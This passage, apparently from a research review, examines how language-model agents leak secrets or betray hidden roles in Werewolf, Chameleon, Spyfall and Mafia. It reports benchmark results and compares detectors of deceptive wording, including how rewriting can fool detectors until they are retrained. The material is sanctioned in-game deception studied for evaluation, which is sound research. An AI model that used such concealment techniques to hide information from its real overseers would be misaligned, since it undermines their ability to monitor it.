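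The formula treats messages as independent, but messages from one game share players and events, so the guesser tends to be right or wrong on them together. If each game supplies *m* messages and the correlation within a game is *ρ*, the required number of messages is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Cui and colleagues' 150 games contained about 36 messages each. At that length, an assumed correlation of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.7, and the test needs about 1,330 messages from 37 games. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 3,530 messages from 98 games. A pilot run can provide an estimate of the correlation. For confidence intervals, Cui and colleagues resampled whole games instead of single messages, which preserves the dependence between messages in the same game.

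Comparing two conditions takes more data than comparing one with chance. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% accuracy between separate sets of games requires about 1,530 independent messages in each set, or about 2,600 with the factor of 1.7. If the constraint only rewrites finished messages, the organiser can use fewer messages by testing each one in both versions. Malik and Awan analysed such pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the messages that the guesser got right in one version and wrong in the other.

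When a test finds no leak, the report should state the smallest leak the test could have detected. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) gives similar information for an experiment on choosing training data. The experiment found no significant difference between two selection rules, but simulations showed that it would have missed a small difference, so Armstrong did not call the rules equivalent.

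### Testing again with the constraint switched on

A before-and-after test should change only the constraint and keep the models, prompts, role assignments and word lists the same. If the constraint affects what agents read during play, the organiser has to run whole new games, because every later message may respond to an altered earlier one.

The guesser, however, needs to be retrained on constrained messages, because the constraint may have replaced the signs it learned to look for with others. If an old guesser's accuracy falls, the secret may be better hidden, or the guesser may be out of date. Armstrong mainly studied how to identify which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, tried to identify 15 bloggers after two programs, DS-PAN and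 Mutant-X, had disguised their writing. Both studies measured accuracy with old and retrained guessers.

| Study and type of rewriting | Chance | Original text | Rewritten text, old guesser | Rewritten text, retrained guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, change of style | 14% | 98.7% | 29.0% | at least 99.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, DS-PAN | 6.7% | 76.7% | 50.7% | 68.6% |
| Zhai and colleagues, Mutant-X | 6.7% | 76.7% | 44.3% | 75.7% |

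All three methods look effective when tested against the old guessers, but most or all of the apparent protection disappears when the guessers are retrained. Armstrong's retrained guesser also used character sequences where the old one used words, which may account for some of the recovery. A guesser trained on three other kinds of rewriting, but not on the exact method being tested, still identified 83.4% of the passages with a changed style.

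Another of Armstrong's classifiers fell from 96.0% to 9.4% accuracy on those passages, which is below chance. Accuracy reliably below chance means the text still contains a pattern, which the classifier links to the wrong answers. A reader who knew about this error could exploit it, so such a score doesn't indicate better concealment than a score at chance.

A constraint can still reduce leakage after the opposing classifier is retrained. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a rewriting method that accounts for each writer's style. The F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, fell from 77 to 35 even after the classifier was retrained on the rewritten text. A reduction that persists after retraining is much better evidence that the rewriting removed information than one measured without retraining.

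If a constraint has been adjusted until a particular guesser fails, the final test needs a new guesser. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to hide writers' race from a classifier used during training, and that classifier's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where chance was 50%. A new classifier of the same design then reached 56.0% on the same data. Their test used the network's internal representations rather than text, but repeatedly adjusting a prompt or filter against one guesser could likewise leave information that another guesser can detect.

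If the guesser is a language model, retraining can mean giving it new labelled examples from constrained games. One of Cui and colleagues' judges went from 54.6% accuracy without examples to 63.7% with four from each role. The retrained guesser's result shows what an opponent could learn after many games, but the old guesser's result is still worth reporting because it approximates what an opponent unfamiliar with the constraint could infer.

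An agent that always writes "pass" would score well if only leakage were measured, so the organiser also has to record what the constraint makes worse. In one example from *I Am No One*, a privacy method reduced a long blog post to a single sentence, which made the author unidentifiable but removed most of the meaning. Another method shortened the post about as much and still failed to hide the author. In games, a message's usefulness to allies can be scored separately from its leakage to an observer, as in *SNEAK* (2026). A practical way to do this is to use two guessers, one with the private information an ally would have and one with only what an opponent would know.

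Win rates need to be recorded separately for each side. They also take far more games to measure than leakage does, because a game may contain 36 messages but has only one result. The 37 games in the earlier example would reveal only very large changes in win rate, since telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 784 games.

The results should also count invalid messages by role. The platform in Cui and colleagues' study treats an empty reply, or a request that fails twice, as a failed speech. If a format rule causes more failures for werewolves than for villagers, players can use the failures to identify the werewolves. An organiser who deletes failed messages before running the guesser will miss that leak.

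## Games with a secret word: how agents say too much

In The Chameleon, players who know the secret word use each other's clues to recognise allies, and the chameleon uses the same clues to work out the word. Karabag and colleagues calculated how often the non-chameleons can win with vaguer or clearer clues. Their results provide a standard for judging language models, regardless of how well the chameleon plays.

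### Why vague and obvious clues both lose

The calculation assumes that the non-chameleons agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows the strategy but not the word. For each possible secret word, the strategy assigns a probability to every clue. Players with the word "grape" might say "wine" 60% of the time and "sweet" 40%, while players with the word "cherry" might say each clue half the time.

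The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. If D_v and D_w are the clue probabilities for the words *v* and *w*,

KL(D_v ‖ D_w) = Σ D_v(*r*) ln [D_v(*r*) / D_w(*r*)]

where the sum runs over all clues *r*. In words, it is the average evidence that one clue gives for the true word *v* over the alternative *w*, on a logarithmic scale. For "grape" over "cherry" it is 0.02, so a clue typically multiplies the odds on "grape" by only about 1.02. If players said "wine" 90% of the time for "grape" but 5% of the time for "cherry", the divergence would be 2.4, and a typical clue would multiply the odds by about 11.

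A strategy is *α-KL pairwise concealing* if it ignores earlier clues and the divergence is at most α for every pair of candidate words. When α is zero, each clue has the same probability whatever the word is, so the clues carry no information about it.

Concealing strategies fail at the vote. The chameleon can pick a candidate word at random and give a clue as if that word were the secret. If the clue probabilities barely depend on the word, this clue looks like everyone else's. With *N* players and *K* candidate words, Karabag and colleagues give the bound

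P(non-chameleons win) ≤ 1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) √((*K* − 1)α/*K*)

Revealing strategies fail after the vote. Here α has a different meaning. It is the smallest total difference between the clue probabilities of any two words, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when no two words share a clue. The chameleon can compare the candidates in pairs, keep the one that best matches the clues it has heard, and name that word even if the others have caught it. When α is at least 1, the bound is

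P(non-chameleons win) ≤ 6(*K* − 1) ((2 − α)/α)^((*N* − 1)α/(2α − 2))

This falls exponentially as players join, because each one gives the chameleon another clue.

The strategy described earlier, of answering with ever shorter lists of candidates, avoids both failures. If *K* = *l*(*N* + 1) for some whole number *l*, it guarantees

P(non-chameleons win) ≥ ((ln(*N* + 1) + 0.4)/*N*) × ((*l* − 1)/*l*)

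The two upper bounds are more reliable at their extremes, where clues carry no information or no two words share a clue, than in between. Reworking the proof for concealing strategies gives a second term *N* times larger than the published one, and the proof for revealing strategies gives a smaller exponent than the published formula. Neither problem affects the extremes. With four players and 16 words, the published formula for revealing strategies exceeds 1 unless α is above about 1.4, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out.

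The most useful figure for judging real games is the win rate of the silent strategy, (*K* − 1)/(*NK*), which is 23% for four players and 16 words. The players don't need to agree to vote for the first speaker, because random votes also pick the chameleon one time in *N*.

### Six models against the 23% baseline

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games for each pairing of models, with 16 candidate words and no discussion. They warned players in the prompt that an obvious clue could help the chameleon and that a cryptic one could make a player look like the chameleon. In the table, the same model plays every role except in the last column, where GPT-5 plays the chameleon.

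| Model giving the clues | Catches the chameleon | Caught chameleon names the word | Wins | Wins against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% | 2% |

GPT-5 caught the chameleon in 64% of games, far above the 25% expected from random votes, but lost every game because the chameleon always named the secret word. Only 84 of its 100 games were valid, mainly because overlong reasoning invalidated the others. With no wins in 84 games, its true win rate could be as high as about 4%, still far below 23%.

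Qwen3 32B has the best win rate in the table because it played against a weak chameleon, also Qwen3. When GPT-5 took over as the chameleon, the proportion of caught chameleons that named the secret word rose from 71% to 91%, and Qwen3's win rate fell from 11% to 2%. In the conference version of the study, Karabag and colleagues reported only the games against GPT-5, the most successful chameleon.

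The first clue reveals the most. Given only the clue from the first non-chameleon to speak, GPT-4.1 named the secret word about 85% of the time, compared with about 95% when given all three clues. Clues from later speakers were much less revealing on their own. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players may notice how much the group has already revealed and become more careful. Another possible explanation is that the first speaker has taken the most obvious association. In either case, a constraint on clues can reduce leakage most when it applies to the first speaker.

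Agents' clues can give the secret word away. For "Burger King", on a list of fast-food chains, three Llama 3.1 players said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". "Whopper" fits only Burger King, though the other two clues also fit other chains on the list. For "Machu Picchu", the clues were "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru". A chameleon needs little skill to guess the word from clues like these. A simple calculation from Google result counts, with no language model involved, identified the word from a single GPT-4o clue about 40% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

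An obvious clue also helps the chameleon blend in, so the non-chameleons can lose the vote as well as give away the word. In a GPT-4.1 game with a list of historical periods, the secret was "industrial revolution" and the four clues were "Factory", "Steam", "Textiles" and "Coal". The chameleon gave one of them, but all four fit the word.

Adding players did not help the non-chameleons. With Llama 3.1 70B in every role, their win rate fell from 14% with three players to 3% with eight, while the win rate for uninformative clues fell from 31% to 12%. Telling the non-chameleons to be cryptic also made little difference to their win rate.

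### Scoring a single clue

*SNEAK*, a benchmark inspired by The Chameleon, gives each message one score for usefulness to allies and another for leakage, so it can show whether a particular clue was too vague or too clear, which a win rate can't. The model sees a category, a list of words (usually 12) and the secret word, then writes a message of one to five words. The word lists come from a survey in which people named members of 117 categories. Almost every listed word serves as the secret once, which gives 1,394 tasks.

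Two simulated readers then judge the message. The ally knows the secret and must pick the real message out of six, where the other five are decoys produced without knowledge of the secret. The opponent sees only the category, the list and the message, and must find the secret word. Each reader gives a probability to every option. If *M* is the number of messages and *W* the number of words,

usefulness = (*p*_ally − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

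leakage = (*p*_opponent − 1/*W*) / (1 − 1/*W*)

score = usefulness × (1 − leakage)

Both measures are 0 at chance and 1 when the reader is certain of the right answer, and results below chance count as 0. Suppose that with 6 messages and 12 words, the ally gives the real message a probability of 0.80 and the opponent gives the secret word 0.30. Usefulness is (0.80 − 0.167)/0.833 = 0.76, leakage is (0.30 − 0.083)/0.917 = 0.24, and the score is 0.76 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.58. The score is 0 if neither reader learns anything from the message, or if both become certain of the right answer.

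A good clue makes sense to a reader who knows the secret word but is hard for anyone else to decode. In one *SNEAK* example, the secret is "hat" and the message is "rabbit". A reader who knows the word thinks of a magician's hat, while a reader with only a list of clothes is unlikely to make the connection. "Fetch" for "dog" is too easy to decode, scoring 100% on usefulness but also 99.9% on leakage. Hints about an occasion or an action, such as "Thanksgiving" for "turkey", tended to help allies with relatively little leakage, while synonyms and hints about what a thing is used for leaked more.

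The table gives average results, with each model answering directly and without extra reasoning steps or revision.

| Source of the message | Usefulness | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, best of three answers | 91.3% | 33.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 59.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.2% | 67.1% | 29.5% |
| *Synonym of the category* | 31.5% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 96.5% | 71.0% | 26.6% |
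| Qwen3 235B | 90.8% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.5% | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 69.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 49.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% |
| *Synonym of the secret word* | 75.7% | 71.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| *Random word* | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

A bare synonym of the category, chosen without considering the secret, scores higher than seven of the nine models. But when the researchers replaced the decoys with ones written by a language model, the synonym's score halved to 14.5%, below all six models they retested. The original decoys were probably too easy to tell apart from a category name.

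Two rows in the table may be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's values are low on both measures, possibly because the software failed to read many of its replies. GPT-5.4's leakage is 50% in the main results but 69% in the test with new decoys. The decoys can't explain the difference because the opponent never sees them, so the two figures probably come from different sets of messages. GPT-5.4 may therefore leak more than the figure in the table.

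The gap between people and models is also hard to interpret because their instructions differed. The models were told to write a message that would "strongly hint" at the secret and set it apart from the other words on the list, while people were told to make the word hard to guess for someone who didn't know it. Some of the models' leakage may therefore come from following the prompt, and an organiser who copies that prompt into a game would be encouraging leaks. Each human figure also comes from the best of three people's answers, on only 117 tasks.

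All these scores come from three language models playing the readers: Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. To check the scores, the researchers gave each of 117 messages to five people. The models agreed with the people's most common answer on 88.9% of the ally tasks but only 66.7% of the opponent tasks. People also agreed much less with one another when guessing the word. Leakage is therefore the less certain of the two measures. It also varies with the reader, as Claude Opus 4.6's leakage was 57% with Mixtral as the opponent and 77% with Llama.

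### Why explaining a suspicion gives away the word

*SNEAK* and the experiments by Karabag and colleagues leave out the discussion before the vote. In SOCIALGYM, He and colleagues included it and found that some models avoid giving away the word in their clues but then name it while discussing whom to accuse.

The ten models tested were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion. Each model played the non-chameleons in 27 games. Five of the ten gave the secret word as a clue in some games, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. In one game where the secret word was "sleet", all four of its players gave "sleet" as their clue.

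GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made this mistake, but GPT-5-mini named the word during the discussion in 70% of its games, and GPT-4o did so in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One of them then told the whole group, including the chameleon, that these clues "all point to rugby".

The task encourages agents to say too much, because a player who accuses someone of giving a poor clue, or defends a good one, has to explain how the clue relates to the secret word. An agent trained to support its claims with reasons will naturally give the strongest reason it has, which is the one fact it is supposed to hide. Leaving out the word itself only partly helps, because an explanation of why "ruck" belongs and "racket" doesn't would still rule out tennis, and so reveal much more than a vote without an explanation.

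In the study by He and colleagues, a caught chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games when somebody had named it in the discussion, compared with 15% when nobody had. The comparison excludes games in which a clue was the word itself. Games were not assigned to the two groups at random, so differences between the models may account for part of the gap. In a manual check of 40 disclosures, a player stated or confirmed the word in 36, and the word was only one of several possibilities in the other four.

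The 15% figure is surprisingly low, given that caught chameleons in Karabag and colleagues' experiments guessed the word at least 71% of the time from clues alone. The two studies used different word lists, but the main reason may be that many of the chameleons in SOCIALGYM were small models, which are easier to catch and worse at decoding clues. If so, a stronger chameleon would have guessed the word more often even when no player had stated it, and counting only the games in which players state the word would miss much of the leakage.

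For the same reason, organisers should be careful when choosing models by benchmark scores. Across the ten models, scores on FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what each person in a conversation knows, correlated strongly with keeping the word out of clues in Chameleon (0.85) and keeping the location secret in Spyfall (0.91). The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were only 0.34 to 0.51. But the Chameleon measure counts only clues, so GPT-4o gets a perfect score despite naming the word in nearly every discussion.

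### Spyfall and games with two similar words

Spyfall players face the same conflict when they answer questions about the secret location. Karabag and colleagues cite an early observation by Kim and Kim (2023) that non-spies rely too heavily on keywords, which gives the spy hints. In SOCIALGYM, six of the ten models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 4B and all four Qwen models) named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games as non-spies. The range is 11% to 78% without the games in which a non-spy only repeated the location after the spy had named it.

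Software can easily count named locations, but counting keywords requires a rule for which ones are too revealing. A fixed list of possible answers makes that rule easier to set. In *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026), every player, including the spy, sees the same 30 candidates. A guesser who has heard nothing has a one-in-30 chance of being right, so an organiser can measure how much each reply raises that chance.

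In Undercover, a player's description can reveal their role as well as their word, because a player whose description doesn't match the others probably holds the minority word. In the games by He and colleagues, the strongest majority players cast 90% to 98% of their first-round votes against an undercover player, while random voting would give 40%. Undercover players can avoid this if they work out the majority word and describe that instead. Those who did were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% of those who kept describing their own word. GPT-5-mini was the only model that switched to the majority word.

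The largest experiment of this kind is the Impostor Game, in which three agents share a word and a fourth has a related one. *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu) reports 90,720 games played with nine models, in which the impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. If a single vote decides the game, the impostor would win 75% of the time under random voting, so the majority gained little from the descriptions where the impostor's win rate was highest. Models that were better at detecting the impostor also tended to win more often, but with so few models the trend could be chance (*p* = 0.17).

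Fu also found that agents who knew their teams and coordinated did worse than agents who didn't know their teams. One possible reason is that teammates who know one another write messages that make the team easier to recognise. Win rates can't confirm this, because they depend on both how much the players revealed and how well the others used it. An organiser could test it by giving the same guesser the descriptions from both versions.

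### A secret word in unrelated writing

In all these games, players talk about the secret deliberately. An agent may also reveal a word while writing about something else, as the work on semantic leakage suggests. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a way to test this without a game. A model receives a secret word, an instruction about secrecy and a writing task such as a story. A guesser, by default the same model, then reads the text and has up to 20 guesses at the word.

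The 15 secret words include objects such as "lighthouse", abstract ideas such as "patience" and neutral words such as "Tuesday". The researchers repeated the story experiment with 15 random nouns and with 15 words that each model chose. They also had models write with no secret word. An organiser could use this comparison to check a word list before play. If guessers often name "lighthouse" after reading stories by a model that never received the word, a correct guess when "lighthouse" is the secret is weaker evidence of a leak.

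## Games with hidden roles: how a werewolf's wording differs from a villager's

A werewolf's public messages can give away its role only through what it talks about and how it phrases it, because it has no secret word to let slip. Cui and colleagues looked for these signs in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf that 12 models played in an online competition. Each game had three ordinary werewolves, a wolf king, four ordinary villagers, and a seer, witch, hunter and guard. The witch has one potion that saves a victim and one that kills, and the hunter and the wolf king can each shoot another player when they die.

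After removing very short messages, duplicates and attempts to plant instructions in other agents' prompts, the researchers had 5,404 public messages. Their main comparison uses 1,394 from ordinary werewolves and 1,791 from ordinary villagers. They left out the special roles because those roles have different speaking duties, and the wolf king because it often imitates those roles.

The groups still differ in three ways: werewolves know their teammates, they want the other side to lose, and some of them falsely claim to be the seer. Nobody checked whether individual statements were true. A werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so the results describe how werewolves talk in general, not only how they lie.

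### More certainty and more doubt

The researchers counted words in 12 categories, using a Chinese dictionary that they had fixed before analysing these games. A message's score in a category is roughly the number of matching words per 100 words. For each category, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from a baseline for the model that wrote the message, the message's length, and a fixed amount added if the writer is a werewolf. That amount is the result of interest because it estimates how far a werewolf's score differs from a villager's when the same model writes both messages at the same length.

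| Category | Werewolf minus villager | 95% interval | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.074 | 0.020 to 0.128 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 0.031 to 0.113 | 0.51 |
| Hedging | +0.059 | 0.025 to 0.093 | 0.51 |
| References to self | +0.036 | 0.021 to 0.051 | 0.51 |
| References to others | +0.147 | 0.107 to 0.187 | 0.55 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 | 0.108 to 0.169 | 0.57 |
| Aggression | −0.122 | −0.176 to −0.068 | 0.44 |

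The last column gives an AUC, calculated as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the rank-biserial correlation, the study's measure of separation. Unlike the differences in the second column, the AUC is not adjusted for model or length.

Werewolves score higher than villagers on both certainty and uncertainty. Both can be true because a werewolf may be firm about one player and doubtful about another, or some werewolves may sound sure while others sound hesitant. Averages over many messages can't distinguish these cases.

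Both differences are also very small. An extra 0.074 matches per 100 words is about one more certainty word in every 1,350 words. If a message at the platform's 240-character limit holds about 150 Chinese words, a werewolf would have to fill nine messages to produce that one extra word, and players in these games averaged about three messages each. With AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, a villager who listened only for certainty or doubt in a single message would do barely better than guessing.

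Aggression is a somewhat better sign. Werewolves used fewer aggressive words than villagers, and the gap was wider between ordinary werewolves and villagers (−0.122) than between the two whole sides (−0.066). Ordinary werewolves and villagers did not differ reliably in negation, defensiveness or game terminology.

Emotional intensification separates the roles best, but the result depends on one word, *tai* ("too"). The category has 13 keywords, including the Chinese words for "extremely" and "shocking". When Cui and colleagues deleted *tai*, the difference between the roles fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Deleting any other keyword left it between 0.134 and 0.146. *Tai* also does not reliably express emotion. One villager used it to call a vote "too absurd", and one werewolf used it in a phrase meaning "does not really support", where it softens the claim.

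Werewolves in this competition therefore wrote "too" more often, but this gives little reason to think they wrote more emotionally. An opponent could still use the word as a clue, whatever it means. But because the clue is a single word, it may have no counterpart in English, and an agent could remove it by no longer using that word.

### What human readers noticed

Three Chinese speakers who knew Werewolf also rated 392 of the messages without seeing the writer's role or model, scoring each of six traits from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). After adjustment for model and length, werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves too much, 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable, 0.26 higher for talking about themselves, and 0.19 higher for emotional emphasis. The raters agreed closely.

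Human raters found no clear difference between werewolves and villagers in confident claims with little basis, although the dictionary count had shown more certainty words. A human reader can try to judge whether a confident speaker has good grounds, which a word count can't measure. The dictionary's emotion scores and the human ratings of emotion were also only weakly correlated across the same messages, at 0.16.

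The four positive results are less independent than they look. Two language models had already rated messages on eight traits, and the researchers kept the four on which those ratings differed between the roles. The human ratings confirm that people notice these differences too, but ratings of messages from new games would be a stronger test.

Over-explaining, the largest of the four differences, is also only partly a matter of style. A faithful paraphrase of a message with three needless justifications would keep all three, so by the paraphrase test much of this leak is in the content, and changing the vocabulary would not remove it.

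### Guessing the role from one message

Cui and colleagues tested whether such differences are enough to identify a werewolf by asking five language models to judge single messages. Each judge saw two labelled messages from each role, written by the same model in other games, and then classified a new message as a werewolf's or a villager's. On 480 messages, half from each role, the judges scored as follows.

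| Judge | No examples | Two examples of each role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 52.9% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.8% | 70.2% |

Every judge improved with the examples, and Qwen gained 16 percentage points. A few samples of how this particular model talks as a werewolf thus helped the judges more than general ideas about how werewolves talk. An agent that repeatedly plays against the same model and remembers those games could collect such samples itself.

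With two examples, GPT-oss reached 60.8% accuracy, but its errors were very uneven. It recognised 41% of the werewolf messages and, by implication, about 80% of the villager messages. It attributed fewer than half of the messages to werewolves, and each such accusation roughly doubled the odds that the speaker was one, which is useful evidence for a vote but far from proof.

Several messages from one speaker may reveal more than a single message. As reported earlier, the AUC for the emotional-intensification score rose from 0.559 for the first turn to 0.642 for the first three. This rise is hard to interpret, partly because the two figures count different players. The gap between the roles also grew during the game, with *r* rising from 0.116 in the first round to 0.198 from the third round on, so each later message may simply reveal more on its own. The score also depends on *tai*, and the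 researchers have not repeated the analysis with another dictionary.

It is unclear whether any of these signs affected who won. Winning werewolf teams used fewer aggressive words and fewer words of uncertainty than losing ones. But the werewolf messages that GPT-oss misclassified as the good side's contained more aggressive words than those it classified correctly, which would make them more like villagers' messages. Surviving longer also changes what a werewolf has to say, so neither comparison can show that a way of speaking helps or harms werewolves.

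### Role duties that look like deception

Classifiers trained on thousands of messages scored much higher than the judges, but their accuracy doesn't show that they detect lies. A classifier using short sequences of characters separated the werewolf side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy. The same method reached 89.8% in separating the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers, who are their allies.

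The two percentages understate the contrast because the comparisons have different baselines. The good side wrote 66% of all the messages, so a program that always answered "good" would score 66% in the first comparison. Special roles and villagers wrote almost equal numbers of messages, so always giving the same answer would score about 50% in the second. The classifier beat these baselines by about 20 points when it separated opponents and about 40 points when it separated allies.

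This is the role-topic confound described earlier. It also applies to impostors, since a werewolf posing as the seer has to announce inspections too. High accuracy in separating werewolves from villagers is therefore not evidence that lying has a distinctive writing style.

Comparing impostors with the players they imitate would be more informative. In a preliminary analysis, Cui and colleagues separated werewolf-side messages that resembled seer claims from real seers' messages with 92.6% accuracy, and other werewolf-side messages from villagers' with 94.4%. However, they put any werewolf-side message containing one of 20 seer-related words in the first group, even if the speaker was only discussing somebody else's claim, so the second group contained none of those words. They describe no such filter for villagers' messages, so if villagers mentioned the seer freely, a classifier could identify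 them by those words alone. The researchers treat both results as tentative, and the second may largely reflect how they selected the messages.

The Werewolf software of Li and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison because it stores what a speaker means separately from the sentence. It records a claimed inspection in the same form whether the claim is true or false, so an experimenter could collect the sentences in which real seers and impostors make the same claim about the same player, and compare only the wording.

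### Giving a model the werewolf role at a fixed point in the game

In real games, werewolves and villagers also experience different events. Cui and colleagues removed that difference in the experiment described earlier by having six models continue the same public messages, once as a villager and twice as a werewolf.

| Category | Werewolf told to speak as a villager | Werewolf told to avoid suspicion |
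|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.164 | +0.178 |
| Uncertainty | +0.053 | +0.049 |
| Hedging | +0.098 | +0.065 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.095 | +0.064 |
| Aggression | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Logical reasoning | −0.043 | −0.072 |

The figures are differences from the villager's score. Certainty and uncertainty both rose, as in the real games, and certainty rose more than twice as much as it did there. Intensification also rose, but without *tai* the difference for the werewolf speaking as a villager was again close to zero. The werewolf prompts named no teammates, so an agent's wording can change even when it doesn't know who its partners are.

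Results for two categories differed from those in the real games. The small fall in aggression could be chance, so werewolves' milder language in real play may depend on knowing their teammates or on what has happened to them so far. Words of logical reasoning became rarer, whereas werewolves in real games used slightly more of them. This may be because only the villager's prompt said that it had no special abilities and could "reason only from public utterances", and mentioning reasoning in a prompt may well produce more of it.

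The same problem affects every row of the table, because the role and the instruction about how to speak changed together. Adding two conditions would separate their effects, a werewolf told to speak normally and a villager told to avoid suspicion. The second is natural, since innocent players also want to avoid being voted out. If villagers with that instruction wrote like the werewolves in this experiment, the "werewolf" wording would be typical of any player worried about being accused.

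### Do models hide better than people?

None of these results includes human players, so they can't show whether models give themselves away more or less than people do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) makes that comparison using the game Mafia. In 35 games, GPT-4o played all ten parts, two mafia and eight innocent bystanders. The agents could speak whenever they chose during a day phase of two and a half minutes, which is closer to human conversation than taking fixed turns. The human games came from an existing collection whose players were recruited online, and 28 of its 44 games were usable.

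GPT-4 Turbo then acted as the detector. It read each transcript up to a certain day, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and named two suspects. The researchers treat low detection accuracy as a sign of good deception.

| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one found | Model games: both found | Human games: at least one found | Human games: both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 0% | 46% | 11% |
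| Day 2 | 51% | 9% | 57% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 13% | 74% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 22% | 63% | 13% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 8% | 59% | 13% |
| Random guesses | 38% | 2% | 40% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively. The overall figures only weakly support this. The gap of six percentage points in finding at least one mafia member is smaller than its standard error, which is about seven points even if all 198 transcripts are treated as independent, and they aren't, because each game supplies up to four of them. In the abstract, they call the result consistent across days, but on day 4 the detector did better on the model games. That reversal is also weak evidence, because only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

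The two sets of transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to deception. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and six in the human games, and the model games had nearly four times as many messages, so the detector had roughly 70 times as much text to read per model game. The researchers considered whether this much text overwhelmed the detector. They argue that it did not, since accuracy rose as the transcripts grew longer.

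But accuracy should rise with each day even if the detector extracts nothing from the conversation. The mafia's victims cannot be mafia, and the detector's explanations refer to the night killings. With ten players, random guessing finds at least one of the two mafia 38% of the time on day 1. After three nights, ruling out the three victims raises this to 52%. The fixed baseline therefore makes the detector look better on later days than it was, and the rise doesn't prove that it handled the long transcripts well.

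The detector also saw how everyone voted and often gave votes as its reason, so its score measures how well the mafia played as a whole, not just how they worded their messages. Evidence from the same human collection suggests that reading the chat may not help a detector much. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues used a language model to turn each game into a list of events, votes, claims and accusations. A program then used that list, without the exact wording, to calculate the probability of every possible assignment of roles.

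Using structured evidence from an observer's point of view, the program gave each player's true role an average probability of 73%, slightly above the 68% for random assignment. A language model that read the chat and the event log did worse than random assignment, averaging 56% or 66% depending on how much of the chat it saw. The paper reports 90% accuracy for the program's single best assignment when it uses only established facts. In that setting, every assignment still possible receives the same score, so the 90% probably reflects how the program breaks ties.

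It is therefore still unclear whether models or people hide their roles better in Mafia. A fairer test would compare games of similar length, withhold the votes and night killings from the detector, and include more than one model.

### Does deception have a style of its own?

Gröndahl and Asokan's 2019 review found no evidence that lying leaves the same stylistic trace across all kinds of human writing, so an organiser cannot assume that a ready-made detector trained on one kind of text will work on another. However, deceptive texts were often emotional, full of certainty words and short on detail. The reviewers attribute these signs to deceptive writers wanting to persuade and often lacking first-hand experience of the subject.

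These features can have opposite effects on a writer's wording, which may explain why studies contradict one another. A fake hotel reviewer may write "I" more often to sound like a real guest, while another liar avoids "I" because there is no experience to describe. Fake positive reviews contained extra positive words and fake negative reviews extra negative ones, so the emotion depended on the writer's intended message. In one study of company conference calls, deceptive finance chiefs used more words of certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more words of hesitation. These explanations apply poorly to Werewolf, where the deceiver knows more about the real situation than the honest players do.

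Later work on human writing has mostly strengthened the negative answer. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combined English collections of deceptive text, including dialogue from online strategy games, and found that detectors trained on one collection transferred poorly to others. Unlike earlier collections, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gave honest and deceptive writers the same task, which was to persuade a reader. It asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true.

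Under these conditions, the usual signs had almost no relation to deception in German or English. Classifiers performed near chance on topics they had not seen. The same methods had scored 0.7 to 0.8 on an older collection of opinions, where chance is 0.5. The researchers conclude that earlier successes came largely from quirks in how each collection was made. However, the study's writers had little to lose, and nobody questioned them about their arguments. The study is therefore strong evidence that no single sign appears in all deceptive text, but weaker evidence about how a player writes when accused.

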